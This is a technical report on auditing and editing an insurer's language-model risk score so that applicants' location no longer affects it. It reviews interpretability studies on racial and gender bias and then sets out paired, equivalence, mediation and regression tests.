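The study that most resembles the insurer's plan is *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025). Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a probe to predict from SAE features whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race, so the probe had to rely mostly on other clues.

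In both models, the most predictive feature responded to the term "African-American". It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. A label that mentioned only ethnicity would have hidden these stereotypes. On its own, the feature ranked a Black patient above a white one 63 percent of the time in the smaller model and 72 percent in the larger.

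Published labels for other features were sometimes wrong for medical text. A feature labelled as vehicle repairs responded to heart-valve replacements, and one labelled as highway development responded to blood flow, apparently because both subjects involve a "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace therefore wrote new labels using clinical notes. An insurer would likewise need to write new labels using surveyors' reports and claims records before trusting a feature labelled "high-risk districts".

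#### What strengthening the feature did

The researchers next strengthened the feature while the models judged whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. None of the explanations gave race as a reason. Strengthening features for white patients had almost no effect in one model and raised the share by 9 points in the other. Those features came from later layers, so the comparison is not exact.

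Like the steering of mortgage decisions, this shows that the feature can affect a judgement, but it doesn't show how much the model's ordinary bias depends on that feature.

#### What suppressing it did

Suppression worked in a simple task where the models invented short descriptions of patients with a given condition. Without intervention, they made most of the patients Black. Setting the feature to zero reduced the share of Black patients from 88 to 46 percent for cocaine abuse, from 85 to 52 percent for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and from 99 to 73 percent for uterine fibroids. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the share less, to 64, 71 and 84 percent.

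The method hardly worked on more realistic cases. The researchers gave the models notes about a patient, stated the patient's race as Black or white, and asked the models to judge the risk of a condition or whether to prescribe pain medication. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards yes as the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no". Before any edit, this lean differed by race by 0.15 to 0.51 in all five combinations of task and model.

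They then set seven race-related features to zero in the smaller model and nine in the larger. Three of the five gaps did not change. The gap for fibroids fell by 0.05, from 0.51, and the gap for high blood pressure by 0.03, from 0.18. Suppressing features in five layers instead of one did not clearly improve the results. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected.

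Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is fairly concentrated in the simple task but spread out and mixed with medical concepts in the realistic ones. Their measurements fit this explanation. No race feature they examined changed the model's lean by more than about 0.07, so most of the largest gap must have come from elsewhere. Tripathy and Buckmann's failure to find a race feature in mortgage decisions is also consistent with it. Suppressing features for medical concepts as well might close the gap, but it could also make the diagnosis worse.

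### Choosing features by effect or by association

Anthropic's steering tests had already shown that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compared two ways of choosing features in Gemma-2-9B. The model had to assign a race or gender to first names, which tests recognition, and to job titles such as engineer and janitor, which tests stereotyping. It also had to assign an education level to each job.

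The researchers chose SAE features by two methods. Attribution estimates how much each feature affects the probability of the answer, and correlation measures how consistently a feature is active when a given group is present. For each method, they set the top 100 features in each layer to zero. They measured racial stereotyping by how far the races assigned to each job were from equal shares.

| Features removed | Racial stereotyping of jobs | Accuracy on the race of names |
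|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 94.9% |
| Chosen by attribution, from names | 0.599 | 92.9% |
| Chosen by correlation, from names | 1.125 | 95.2% |
| Chosen by both methods, from names | 1.784 | 95.1% |

For race, removing the features selected by attribution reduced stereotyping by 34 percent and lowered recognition by about 2 points. Removing the features most closely associated with race made stereotyping worse, and removing those that both methods selected nearly doubled it. For gender, removing the features selected by attribution reduced stereotyping by 6 percent and slightly improved recognition. These results support choosing location features by their measured effect on the risk score.

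The features chosen by attribution mostly responded to formal language, technical terms and academic writing. Shan and Mueller interpret these as proxies for competence, which the model associates with particular groups. An insurance model might similarly penalise Millside through features for terse or ungrammatical remarks, even if none of those features seems to be about location.

#### Side effects on other answers

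For education, removing the features chosen by attribution widened the gap between the model's answers and official employment statistics by 75.5 percent, while removing those chosen by correlation narrowed it by 31 percent. The gap widened with attribution because the model answered "Bachelor" for many jobs regardless of what they required. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse, in which a model defaults to the most common answer once more specific information is gone.

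The edit reduced racial stereotyping for engineers and sheriffs but increased it for janitors and carpenters. An insurer might likewise see the average gap between districts shrink while the gap for one type of building grows.

Removing the attribution features also made the output less regular. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose by 30 percent on average, though by only 3.4 percent in the best test on race. The attribution edits did little to reduce bias when the prompt asked for the group before the job instead of after it, so which features matter can depend on the order of the answer.

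Assigning a race to the word "janitor" is very different from judging a loan or insurance application, so the study is better evidence about how to select features than about how much bias an edit would remove from a real decision.

### Steering towards an unstereotyped answer

An edit can also push the model away from stereotyped answers while leaving its information about race unchanged. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) did this in Mistral 7B, using a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias, including race, gender and age. They used questions from BBQ, the stereotype test that Anthropic also used to study features. In one example, the police stop a car with two people in it, and the model has to say who was driving. The text doesn't give the answer, but a model may guess from the names.

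For each kind of bias, the researchers took 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer, with one answer more stereotyped than the other. They found the main direction along which the activations differed within pairs and added it to the activations in a middle layer. They tuned its strength on separate questions.

| Test | Unedited | Instruction | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
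| BBQ, questions on race | 55.5 | 62.2 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| BBQ, average of eight biases | 52.1 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias, average of six | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet, average of three | 70.6 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 50.7 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

Higher scores are better. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to provoke biased answers, and StereoSet measures the probability a model assigns to stereotyped sentences. The benefit carried over well to CLEAR-Bias but barely to StereoSet, where the vector for religion made the score worse.

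Unlike the hiring study, this study includes a comparison with fine-tuning, but the comparison is weak. The fine-tuned model scored 27.3 percent on a general test with four options per question, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The training had evidently damaged the model, and gentler training might have done much better.

An insurer would struggle to copy the method directly. It could build pairs of answers, one that relies on location and one that doesn't, but it couldn't tell from a risk score of 68 whether the model used the district. Using the vector would also leave information about the district in the activations, as would strengthening a feature for impartiality.

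### Why some edits worked better than others

The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they can't be ranked by their percentages. The table compares what each study edited, which cue the model received and what happened under new conditions.

| Study | Kind of edit | Kind of cue | Effect on bias | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Two directions moved to a midpoint, at all layers and tokens | Names and pronouns | Racial gaps of up to 11.6 points fell below 1 on average | Good, from invented scenarios to real résumés and from names to colleges |
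| Nguyen and Tan | Large subspace averaged, at one layer and token | Names | Fell by 38 to 57 percent in Gemma; mixed in Llama | Partial between tasks, poor when the format changed or race was explicit |
| Ahsan and Wallace | Race features set to zero, mostly in one layer | Medical condition, or race stated in a note | Large fall in invented patients | Little effect on realistic notes |
| Shan and Mueller | 100 features per layer set to zero | Job titles | Racial stereotyping fell by 34 percent with the best method | Weak when the answer's order changed |
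| Siddique and colleagues | Vector for unstereotyped answers added in a middle layer | People described in questions | Accuracy rose by 12.8 points | Good on one other bias test, slight on another |

The hiring edit probably succeeded partly because it was applied at every token and layer, which left fewer places from which a later layer could recover race. That can't be the whole explanation, because suppressing clinical features in five layers did no better than suppressing them in one. The choice of direction also matters. Subtracting one group's average from the other's captures whatever differs consistently between them along a single direction, even if no SAE feature has a recognisable label for it.

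The replacement value also seems to matter. Gemma-3 broke down when the researchers set its demographic directions to zero but worked when they used a midpoint instead. The small Gemma model rejected every job applicant after projection but not after averaging. Both results are further reasons to prefer an average value to zero.

Model size may also have helped. The hiring models had 12 to 27 billion parameters, while the others had 2 to 9 billion. Nobody has run all these edits on the same model and decision, which would be the obvious way to separate the explanations.

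The results may also differ because of how the prompts conveyed race, which would be less reassuring for an insurer. The most successful edit dealt with race that the résumé only implied. When a prompt stated race outright, the clinical edit had little effect and the admissions edit did no better than a crude control. An insurance form states the address outright, so the evidence is weakest for the case that matters most to the insurer.

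### From race and gender to location

The midpoint edit seems the best starting point for location, but there are many more districts than groups in these studies. One direction separates the averages of two groups, while separating those of 200 districts could take up to 199, by the same reasoning that limits LEACE. Some of these directions would probably be redundant, since a model holds much of the same information about neighbouring districts. Removing only the direction between high-risk and low-risk districts would be simpler, but the model could still distinguish districts within each group.

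The midpoint would also need a new definition, because a simple average of Parkhill and Millside might be an unusual value for a model that also handles farms and seaside flats. An insurer could instead set every application to an average over all districts, with the same fixed weights for everyone, as in the discrimination-free price.

#### Real applicants or swapped addresses

Houses differ between districts, so it matters which applications the analysts use to calculate the direction. In the two-district example, g stands for a Millside address and h for an old house. To apply the midpoint edit, the analysts could calculate the direction by comparing each application with a copy that has the address swapped, or by comparing real applicants from the two districts.

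| Direction calculated from | Paired gap | Area gap | Effect of an old house on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2 | 2.6 | +1 |
| Same applications, swapped addresses | 0 | 0.6 | +1 |
| Real applicants from each district | 0.09 | 0 | −0.15 |

Swapped addresses differ only in g, so the edit leaves building age unchanged and produces the discrimination-free ranking. Real applicants also differ in h, so the direction based on them includes building age. Removing that direction makes an old house score slightly lower than a newer one in the same district, although old houses cost more to insure. An analyst who looked only at the two gaps might prefer the version based on real applicants.

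The swapped-address direction covers proxies only if the model represents them in the same way as the address, as it seems to have done with colleges and names. If a remark about the tram depot affects the score through a separate feature, the edit won't remove that effect. Adding pairs that differ in such remarks would help, provided the remarks contain nothing relevant to the building. "Above the old tram depot" might not meet that condition, since it could also be a fair reason to worry about vibration or fire.

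#### Pressures that differ from race

Developers have probably trained their models against racial and gender bias, which would explain why the hiring models treated groups equally under simple prompts. They have much less reason to train a model to ignore districts. A location effect may be easier to detect than a racial one, since no earlier training hides it, but the model may also rely more heavily on location when judging risk.

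Location and ethnicity may share features too. Ahsan and Wallace's list of race-related features in the larger Gemma model included three with geographic labels, one of which was "Geographic or ethnic identifiers". Suppressing a similar feature to stop an insurance model from using location could also change how it responds to an applicant's nationality or language.

The experiments are also silent on relearning, because none of the five trained an edited model further.

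## How to test whether location still affects the decision

Studies of hiring, admissions and medicine can help an insurer choose which edit to try, but they can't show whether the edit worked on the insurer's own model. The insurer has to test that model, and it should decide what would count as success before running any tests.

### Defining the forbidden use

The claim that the model doesn't use location is too vague to test. In the running case, the insurer may charge a territory rate but may not let location affect the risk score. A testable claim is that, among applications with the same building condition and claims history, the district makes no difference to the score or to the decision to refer an application to an underwriter.

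The insurer then lists the approved factors, such as the roof, the wiring and past claims, and decides whether doubtful ones, such as the remark about the tram depot, are legitimate. If the analysts make that decision after seeing the results, they can explain away almost any gap.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* recommends fixing all such choices in advance, including the largest gap the insurer will tolerate, because that tolerance can determine whether the insurer passes. The paper analysed car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois and compared mostly minority ZIP codes with white ones of similar risk. To pass, a company's price ratio had to lie between 0.80 and 1.25, and its price gap had to be less than 5 percent of the average premium. USAA Casualty charged 1.095 times as much in minority areas, which met the ratio limit but failed the 5 percent limit. In the running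 case, suppose the insurer tolerates a paired gap of up to 1 point in the score and half a percentage point in referrals.

The test also needs to define which factors should still affect the score. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) distinguishes invariance requirements, under which a concept must not affect the output, from dependence requirements, under which it must. A model that gives every applicant a score of 50 meets an invariance requirement for district but fails a dependence requirement for wiring.

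### Applications that differ only in location

The basic test compares pairs of applications that describe the same house and owner but give different locations. The analysts change the postcode, street and district together so that the address stays consistent. They need many addresses from each district, because a thousand applications with the same Millside address would measure only the effect of that address. As controls, they can swap one Parkhill street for another to see how much the score moves when the address changes but the district doesn't, and run the same application twice to see how much it moves by chance.

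In other pairs, the analysts should leave the address blank and change only an indirect cue to location, such as a school, a railway station or a remark. A fair pair would replace the old tram depot with a similar depot in Parkhill, so that any real risk from living above a depot stays the same.

Cyberey and colleagues' credit-scoring experiment shows why an insurer needs to test both stated location and details that imply it. When the application stated the person's gender, Llama-3.1-8B's predicted probability of bad credit was only 0.7 percentage points lower for women than for men. The researchers then replaced the stated gender with first names. The difference was 0.5 points when they excluded only the most ambiguous names, but 4.3 points when they kept only the most strongly gendered ones. In a finance model, women's predicted risk was 1.1 points higher than men's when the application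 stated their gender, but 1.8 points lower when it used strongly gendered names instead.

An insurer can grade its own cues in the same way, by using past applications to calculate what share of the people who mention a given school or landmark live in Millside. The analysts can then test strong and weak cues separately, because mixing them would dilute the effect of the strong ones.

The analysts should also reserve some location cues while they choose the feature. If they choose it using postcodes and street names, they can keep the stations, schools and tram depot for the final test. An edit that blocks only the word "Millside" would then do well on the pairs used to develop it and badly on the reserved ones. Reserving a whole city would also be sensible, because the results of the zip code audit differed so much between cities.

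### Gaps before and after the edit

The analysts run every pair through the unedited and edited models to measure the paired gap, and run real applications through both models to measure the area gap. In the running case, the paired gap is 8 points before the edit and the area gap is 14.

A fall in the gap doesn't by itself show that the feature was responsible. In the admissions study, removing random dimensions sometimes reduced bias about as much as removing the race subspace. The analysts should therefore repeat the edit with perhaps 200 random features that are active about as often and as strongly on the same applications. If suppressing the "high-risk districts" feature cuts the paired gap from 8 points to 1, while suppressing the random features leaves it between 7 and 9, the reduction is specific to that feature.

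They also need to check accuracy, which is awkward because location really does predict losses. A successful edit should make the score slightly worse at predicting claims, so a small loss of accuracy is no reason to reject it. A better check is whether the approved factors still have their normal influence. Cyberey and colleagues measured this with the first-order Sobol' index, which is the share of the variation in the output that a single fact accounts for:

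S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

Here y is the output and x_i is one fact, such as the applicant's credit history. When the researchers steered gender inside the model, the index for the five most influential facts changed by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.07 when they added names to the text. An insurer would worry if the index for old wiring fell from, say, 0.30 to 0.15 after the edit.

The index assumes that the facts are independent of one another, but building age and district are not independent. The analysts can avoid this problem by constructing applications in which every combination of roof, wiring and district occurs equally often, although some of the houses will be implausible.

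### Why a non-significant gap is not enough

Suppose an insurer tests referrals after its edit and gets the same numbers as Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test. Out of 1,500 pairs, the model would refer only the Millside version in 12 and only the Parkhill version in 10.

McNemar's test uses only these 22 discordant pairs. If the district made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would then occur about 83 percent of the time, so the result is far from statistically significant.

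That doesn't prove that the gap is zero. The estimated gap and its standard error are:

Gap = (12 − 10) / 1,500 = 0.13 percentage points

Standard error = √(12 + 10 − (12 − 10)² / 1,500) / 1,500 = 0.31 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about −0.5 to 0.75 points. The data therefore fit both no gap and a gap of 0.75 points against Millside. If 20,000 people there applied in a year, a gap that size would mean 150 extra referrals. A smaller test would be even easier to pass. If 100 pairs showed no differences, the true share of discordant pairs could still be about 3 percent.

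In an equivalence test, the analysts start by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, rather than that there is no gap. The model passes only if the data rule this assumption out. The analysts test the upper and lower limits separately, each at the 5 percent level, which amounts to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies within the tolerance. In this example the interval runs from −0.38 to 0.65 points, so the model fails at the insurer's chosen tolerance of half a point, though it would pass at 1 point.

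The model has not failed either, since the interval also includes gaps well within the tolerance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* calls this verdict "insufficient information" and reserves "fail" for intervals that lie entirely outside the tolerance. The insurer needs more data. If the true gap is zero and the share of discordant pairs stays the same, about 5,000 pairs would give the model an 80 percent chance of passing. The paper's formula gives about 3,600, but it allows for only one side of the tolerance. With about 3,600 pairs, a model with no gap would pass only about 60 percent of the time.

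Testing the score takes far fewer pairs than testing the yes-or-no decision. Suppose the paired gap after the edit averages 0.4 points, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 6 points. With 1,500 pairs, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.15 to 0.65. A conventional test would find this gap significant, but the whole interval is within the tolerance of 1 point. The insurer should still test referrals, because a small shift in the score can change whether an applicant close to the threshold of 70 is referred.

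An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If the edit left half the applicants 4 points worse off in Millside and the other half 4 points better off, the average paired gap would be zero. The analysts should also report the average size of the differences regardless of sign, and compare it with the variation they get from running the same application twice. They should also examine each type of building separately.

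### Swapping the feature between paired runs

To estimate how much of the location effect passes through one feature, the analysts can swap its value between the two versions of an application. They run the Parkhill version and save the feature's value at each token. They then run the Millside version with those values in place of its own and leave everything else alone. M is the average score of the Millside versions, P is the average score of the Parkhill versions, and M* is the average score of the Millside versions after the swap:

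Share passing through the feature = (M − M*) / (M − P)

If the averages are 66, 58 and 60, the share is (66 − 60)/(66 − 58), or 75 percent. The analysts should calculate the share from the averages, because a ratio for each pair would be enormous wherever the two versions scored almost the same. They should also make the reverse swap, putting Millside's values into the Parkhill runs. If that raises the score by only 2 points, the feature's effect depends on which other features are active, so no single percentage describes it.

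This approach is called causal mediation analysis. Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to trace gender bias through particular attention heads and neurons, according to Cyberey and colleagues.

Swapping can also reveal whether later layers compensate for the change. The analysts repeat the swap while holding one later layer at a time to its original output. If the swap then changes the score more, that layer was compensating, and if it changes the score less, the layer was passing the signal on. In the earlier counterweight example, swapping the main location feature lowers the score by 6 points when the counterweight can change and by 12 when the analysts hold it fixed, so the counterweight was compensating for 6 points.

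#### Misleading swaps

A swap can change the score through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 for Millside and 0 for Parkhill but has no effect on the score. Another number is 0 for both districts, but each unit of it would add 10 points. Neither number contributes to the score difference between the districts. If the feature's direction weights the two numbers equally, replacing the feature's Millside value with its Parkhill value moves the Millside activations from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the score falls by 5 points. If the paired gap is 8 points and has other causes, the formula would still assign 63 percent of it to this feature.

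The value of −0.5 shows the problem, because no application produces it. The analysts should check whether their swaps create activations outside the range found in real applications. They can also swap both numbers together, which changes nothing in this example.

A simpler mistake is to swap feature values between two different applicants. Their houses differ as well as their districts, so swapping a feature that responds to both location and old wiring would transfer information about both. Even when two applications differ only in address, the addresses should contain the same number of tokens so that each value goes to the matching position.

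### Pushing the location signal up and down

Swapping only uses values that occur in the test applications. Cyberey and colleagues propose a harsher test, which they call white-box sensitivity auditing because it requires access to the model's internals. They first find a direction v for a concept, using separate texts and giving more weight to those in which the model itself associates the text strongly with one group. They remove stated gender or race from the applications and change the activations in one layer:

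x′ = x − ρu + λv

Here u is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far the application lies from a neutral reference point along u. Subtracting ρu moves every application to the same neutral position along u. The researchers then vary λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and fit a straight line to the model's answers. The slope measures the model's sensitivity to the concept, and the model meets an invariance requirement if the slope is close enough to zero.

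They tried this on credit scoring, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. For admissions and medicine, steering and ordinary tests both found little bias in most models, which suggests steering doesn't find bias everywhere. The table shows some of the other results in percentage points. Negative figures for credit mean a lower predicted risk for women, and positive figures for convictions mean more convictions for Black defendants. The implied cues are strongly gendered names for credit and dialect for convictions.

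| Task and model | Group stated | Group implied | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit, Llama-3.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Bad credit, finance model | 1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| Conviction, Llama-3.1 | −14.4 | −1.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Conviction, legal model | −14.7 | 2.9 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

The credit results are encouraging because steering revealed a dependence on gender that stating the gender had missed, and tests with strongly gendered names confirmed it. The conviction results are harder to interpret. Stating that a defendant was Black made both models much less likely to convict, but steering them towards the same concept made them more likely to. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models often assigned a sentence to a different racial group from the one in the dataset. Developers may also have trained the models to be careful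 when a prompt mentions race.

The legal model's sensitivity fell from 19.7 to 4.6 when the researchers derived the vector from a different set of texts. They attribute the drop to the two vectors' different layers and scales. An insurer should therefore use at least two vectors and trust the direction of an effect more than its size.

For the running case, the analysts could derive a Millside vector from the reserved cues and add it at a layer before the edit. If the edited model's score barely changes, that is good evidence that the edit also blocks strong location signals. If the score does change, the model can still respond to location, but the analysts need the paired tests to determine whether it does so on ordinary applications.

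### Looking for location in later layers

Probes can show where information about location survives. The analysts train a separate probe on each layer of the edited model and test it on applicants it was not trained on. Suppose the probes identify the district 82 percent of the time just after the edit at layer 20 but 95 percent of the time at layer 23. The layers in between have recovered the district, probably from the address, so layer 23 would be a sensible place for a second edit.

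The right baseline for these figures is how accurately the approved factors alone predict location, not how accurate a guess would be. In the two-district example, the age of the house is enough to identify the district correctly 80 percent of the time. A probe that does no better than this baseline has found nothing that the insurer needs to remove. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* describes a similar check by du Preez and colleagues, who predict the protected characteristic from the other rating variables. High accuracy shows that those variables could act as proxies, but not how much they affect any particular price.

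A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it. Training adjusts the probe's weights only to find the district. The model's later layers have their own weights and may ignore the direction that the probe relies on, as Gemma mostly did with the racial difference in its mortgage decisions. The analysts can test whether the recovered signal matters by swapping its value at layer 23 between paired runs and checking whether the score changes.

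A linear probe's failure to find location also proves little about whether the model still uses it, as the tests of LEACE showed. An insurer should use probes to decide where to look next, and use the model's decisions to judge whether location still affects them.

### Searching for what remains

If a gap remains, the analysts suppress each of the other features in turn, along with the first, and rank them by how much this reduces the gap. They should include features that seemed harmless before the edit, in case these are backups, and should not exclude any feature because of its label.

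One SAE may not contain all the relevant features. Gadgil and colleagues trained the same kind of large SAE several times on Gemma 2 2B and compared each feature with its closest match in the other runs. The average similarity was only 0.27, where 1 means the same direction. They also found that a concept may need more than one feature. When they used SAEs trained in sequence to sort news articles by topic, accuracy was 76 percent with the best feature and 80 percent with the best two. An insurer should search several SAEs and also try the direction given by the difference between the average activations of paired applications. That direction doesn't depend on an SAE.

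With 16,000 features to choose from, some will appear by chance to reduce the gap, and the analysts will pick those. They should search on one set of applications, choose the final list, and then measure the gap once on the reserved cues. If they change the list after that, they need new reserved cues.

A search for more features to suppress can also narrow the gap between Millside and other areas without reducing the model's use of location. For example, if the model gives Parkhill houses credit for burglar alarms, suppressing the alarm feature could narrow the gap by removing that credit. Repeating the check on approved factors after adding each feature to the suppressed set would show this.

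### The regression test that regulators proposed

Paired tests can't show whether an approved factor has absorbed part of the location effect, as old housing did in the refitted formula. Regulators have proposed regressions on real applications, which may help if the insurer analyses the right outcome.

The most detailed version is the Colorado Division of Insurance's draft for life insurers, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data*. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates while controlling for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy. If a difference was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, they would fit two more regressions with all the rating variables, one with race and one without. Any variable from external consumer data whose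 coefficient differed between the two would count as unfairly discriminatory. Taken literally, this rule would apply that label to almost every such variable, because two regressions on real data rarely give identical coefficients.

Colorado has not adopted the draft. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), life insurers did not have to describe such tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports but were expected to do so afterwards. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, in June 2026 the state extended the exemption until it adopts testing rules and also applied it to car and health insurers.

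New York's final circular largely kept the wording proposed in January 2024, according to the law firm Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024). The proposal listed several measures, including the ratio of two groups' approval rates, but *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* notes that it did not specify whether insurers should first control for legitimate risk factors. A home insurer should control for them, or it will mistake the effect of Millside's old wiring for an effect of location.

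#### Choosing the outcome to regress

The two-district example shows what comparing coefficients can detect. The table gives the coefficient on old housing in regressions with and without the district. One row covers a new case, where half of Millside's applicants mention the tram depot, regardless of the age of their house, and the model adds 2 units when they do.

| Outcome in the regression | Without district | With district | Shift |
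|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Score with 1.2 of the 2.0 suppressed | 1.48 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Score with all of g suppressed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score that uses the tram depot remark | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Score with weight shared in training, then g suppressed | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Score refitted without g | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Actual claims | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The test detects the tram depot remark, which a paired test of addresses would miss. Because the remark is not among the approved factors in the regression, its effect shows up as a coefficient of 1 on the district. The test also correctly finds no effect of location in the fully suppressed score. But it finds none in the refitted score either, even though more than half of that score's weight on old housing comes from location. The refitted score depends only on the age of the house, so adding the district to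 the regression changes nothing.

To catch an overweighted factor, the insurer has to run the regression on claims. When that regression includes the district, it gives old housing its proper weight of 1. The US Federal Trade Commission used this approach in 2007, when it compared models of claims costs to see whether credit-based insurance scores acted as a proxy for race. The insurer should therefore run one regression on the score to find cues outside the approved list, and another on claims to check the weights of the approved factors.

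#### Standard errors for a fixed formula

The usual standard errors for these regressions are wrong when the outcome comes from an algorithm. They assume that the same applicant could receive a different price by chance, but most pricing algorithms always return the same price for the same details. The part of the price that the regression leaves unexplained is the gap between the algorithm's complicated formula and the regression's simple one, and this gap can easily vary with the district. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* recommends HC3 standard errors, which remain valid here. In the Illinois data, they ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so it was impossible to know in advance whether the usual ones were too small or too large.

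The correction matters much more when comparing coefficients. Both regressions use the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. The usual formula treats the regressions as independent, so it greatly overstates the uncertainty. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient on area risk shifted by 12.5 percent when the regression included the area's minority status. That shift was 1.3 standard errors under the usual formula and 15.7 under the corrected one. Across the 34 companies, no shifts were significant under the usual formula, and all 34 were under the corrected one.

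Significance alone is no more useful here than in the paired test, so the researchers also required a shift of at least 10 percent, a threshold they chose themselves. Sixteen companies exceeded it. The regressions controlled only for average losses in the area and whether the area was in Chicago, so some of the shifts might disappear with better data. An insurer has much better data on its own applicants and knows their districts, but with 200 districts it would have to combine them into groups or adjust for making many comparisons.

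### Stated reasons and repeat tests

Location can also affect outputs other than the score, so the analysts should compare the reasons for refusal and any recommended inspections, again in pairs. To compare reasons, they can use pairs in which the model would refuse both versions, as the mortgage audit did. If "roof condition" appears more often for Millside when the surveyor's description of the roof is identical, location still affects the output, but in a different form. With ten possible reasons, each tested at the 5 percent level, there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, so the analysts should use a stricter level for each. They should also compare the unedited model's reasons, because a difference that existed before the edit comes through a route that the edit missed.

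A pass applies only to the version the insurer tested. The analysts should record the model version, the prompt, the list of suppressed features and every test result, and rerun all the tests after any change to the prompt, the application form or the model's training. After retraining, they should test the model with the old edit on and with it off. If the gap has returned even with the edit on, the model now uses location in a way the old edit doesn't cover, and the analysts need to search for features again.

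Regulators are also moving towards repeated tests. The Colorado draft required annual testing, and further tests to show that any remedy had worked. Connecticut's proposal would require ongoing testing, and insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

### Matching results to diagnoses

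An outside auditor could do much of this procedure without access to the model's internals. Paired tests, equivalence tests, both regressions and the comparison of reasons need only the applications, the model's answers and the claims records, provided the insurer lets the auditor run the model with the edit on and off. Suppressing random features, swapping values, steering, probing and searching for other features require access to the activations. Without that access, an auditor could show that a gap remains, but would struggle to tell whether it came from a remaining route or from the model compensating for the edit.

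Some results will fit more than one diagnosis, because a model can both compensate for an edit and have a route that the edit missed. If any important interval is too wide to distinguish between diagnoses, the insurer should collect more data before choosing one.

| Diagnosis | Gap when the stated address changes | Gap when only reserved cues change | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Within tolerance | Within tolerance | District has no effect on the score once approved factors are known; their weights match claims; reasons don't differ |
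| Remaining route from the address | Smaller, but outside tolerance | Either | Swapping another feature accounts for much of the remaining gap |
| Remaining route through a proxy | Within tolerance | Outside tolerance, or within it if an approved factor is the proxy | District still affects the score, or an approved factor has more weight than claims justify |
| Compensation | Falls less than the feature's own contribution | Either | The edit works better when analysts hold certain later layers fixed |
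| Relearning | Within tolerance before retraining, outside it afterwards | Often follows the same pattern | The gap returns with the same prompt and test applications |
| Changed form | Within tolerance for the score | Within tolerance for the score | Reasons or recommended inspections begin to differ by district after the edit |
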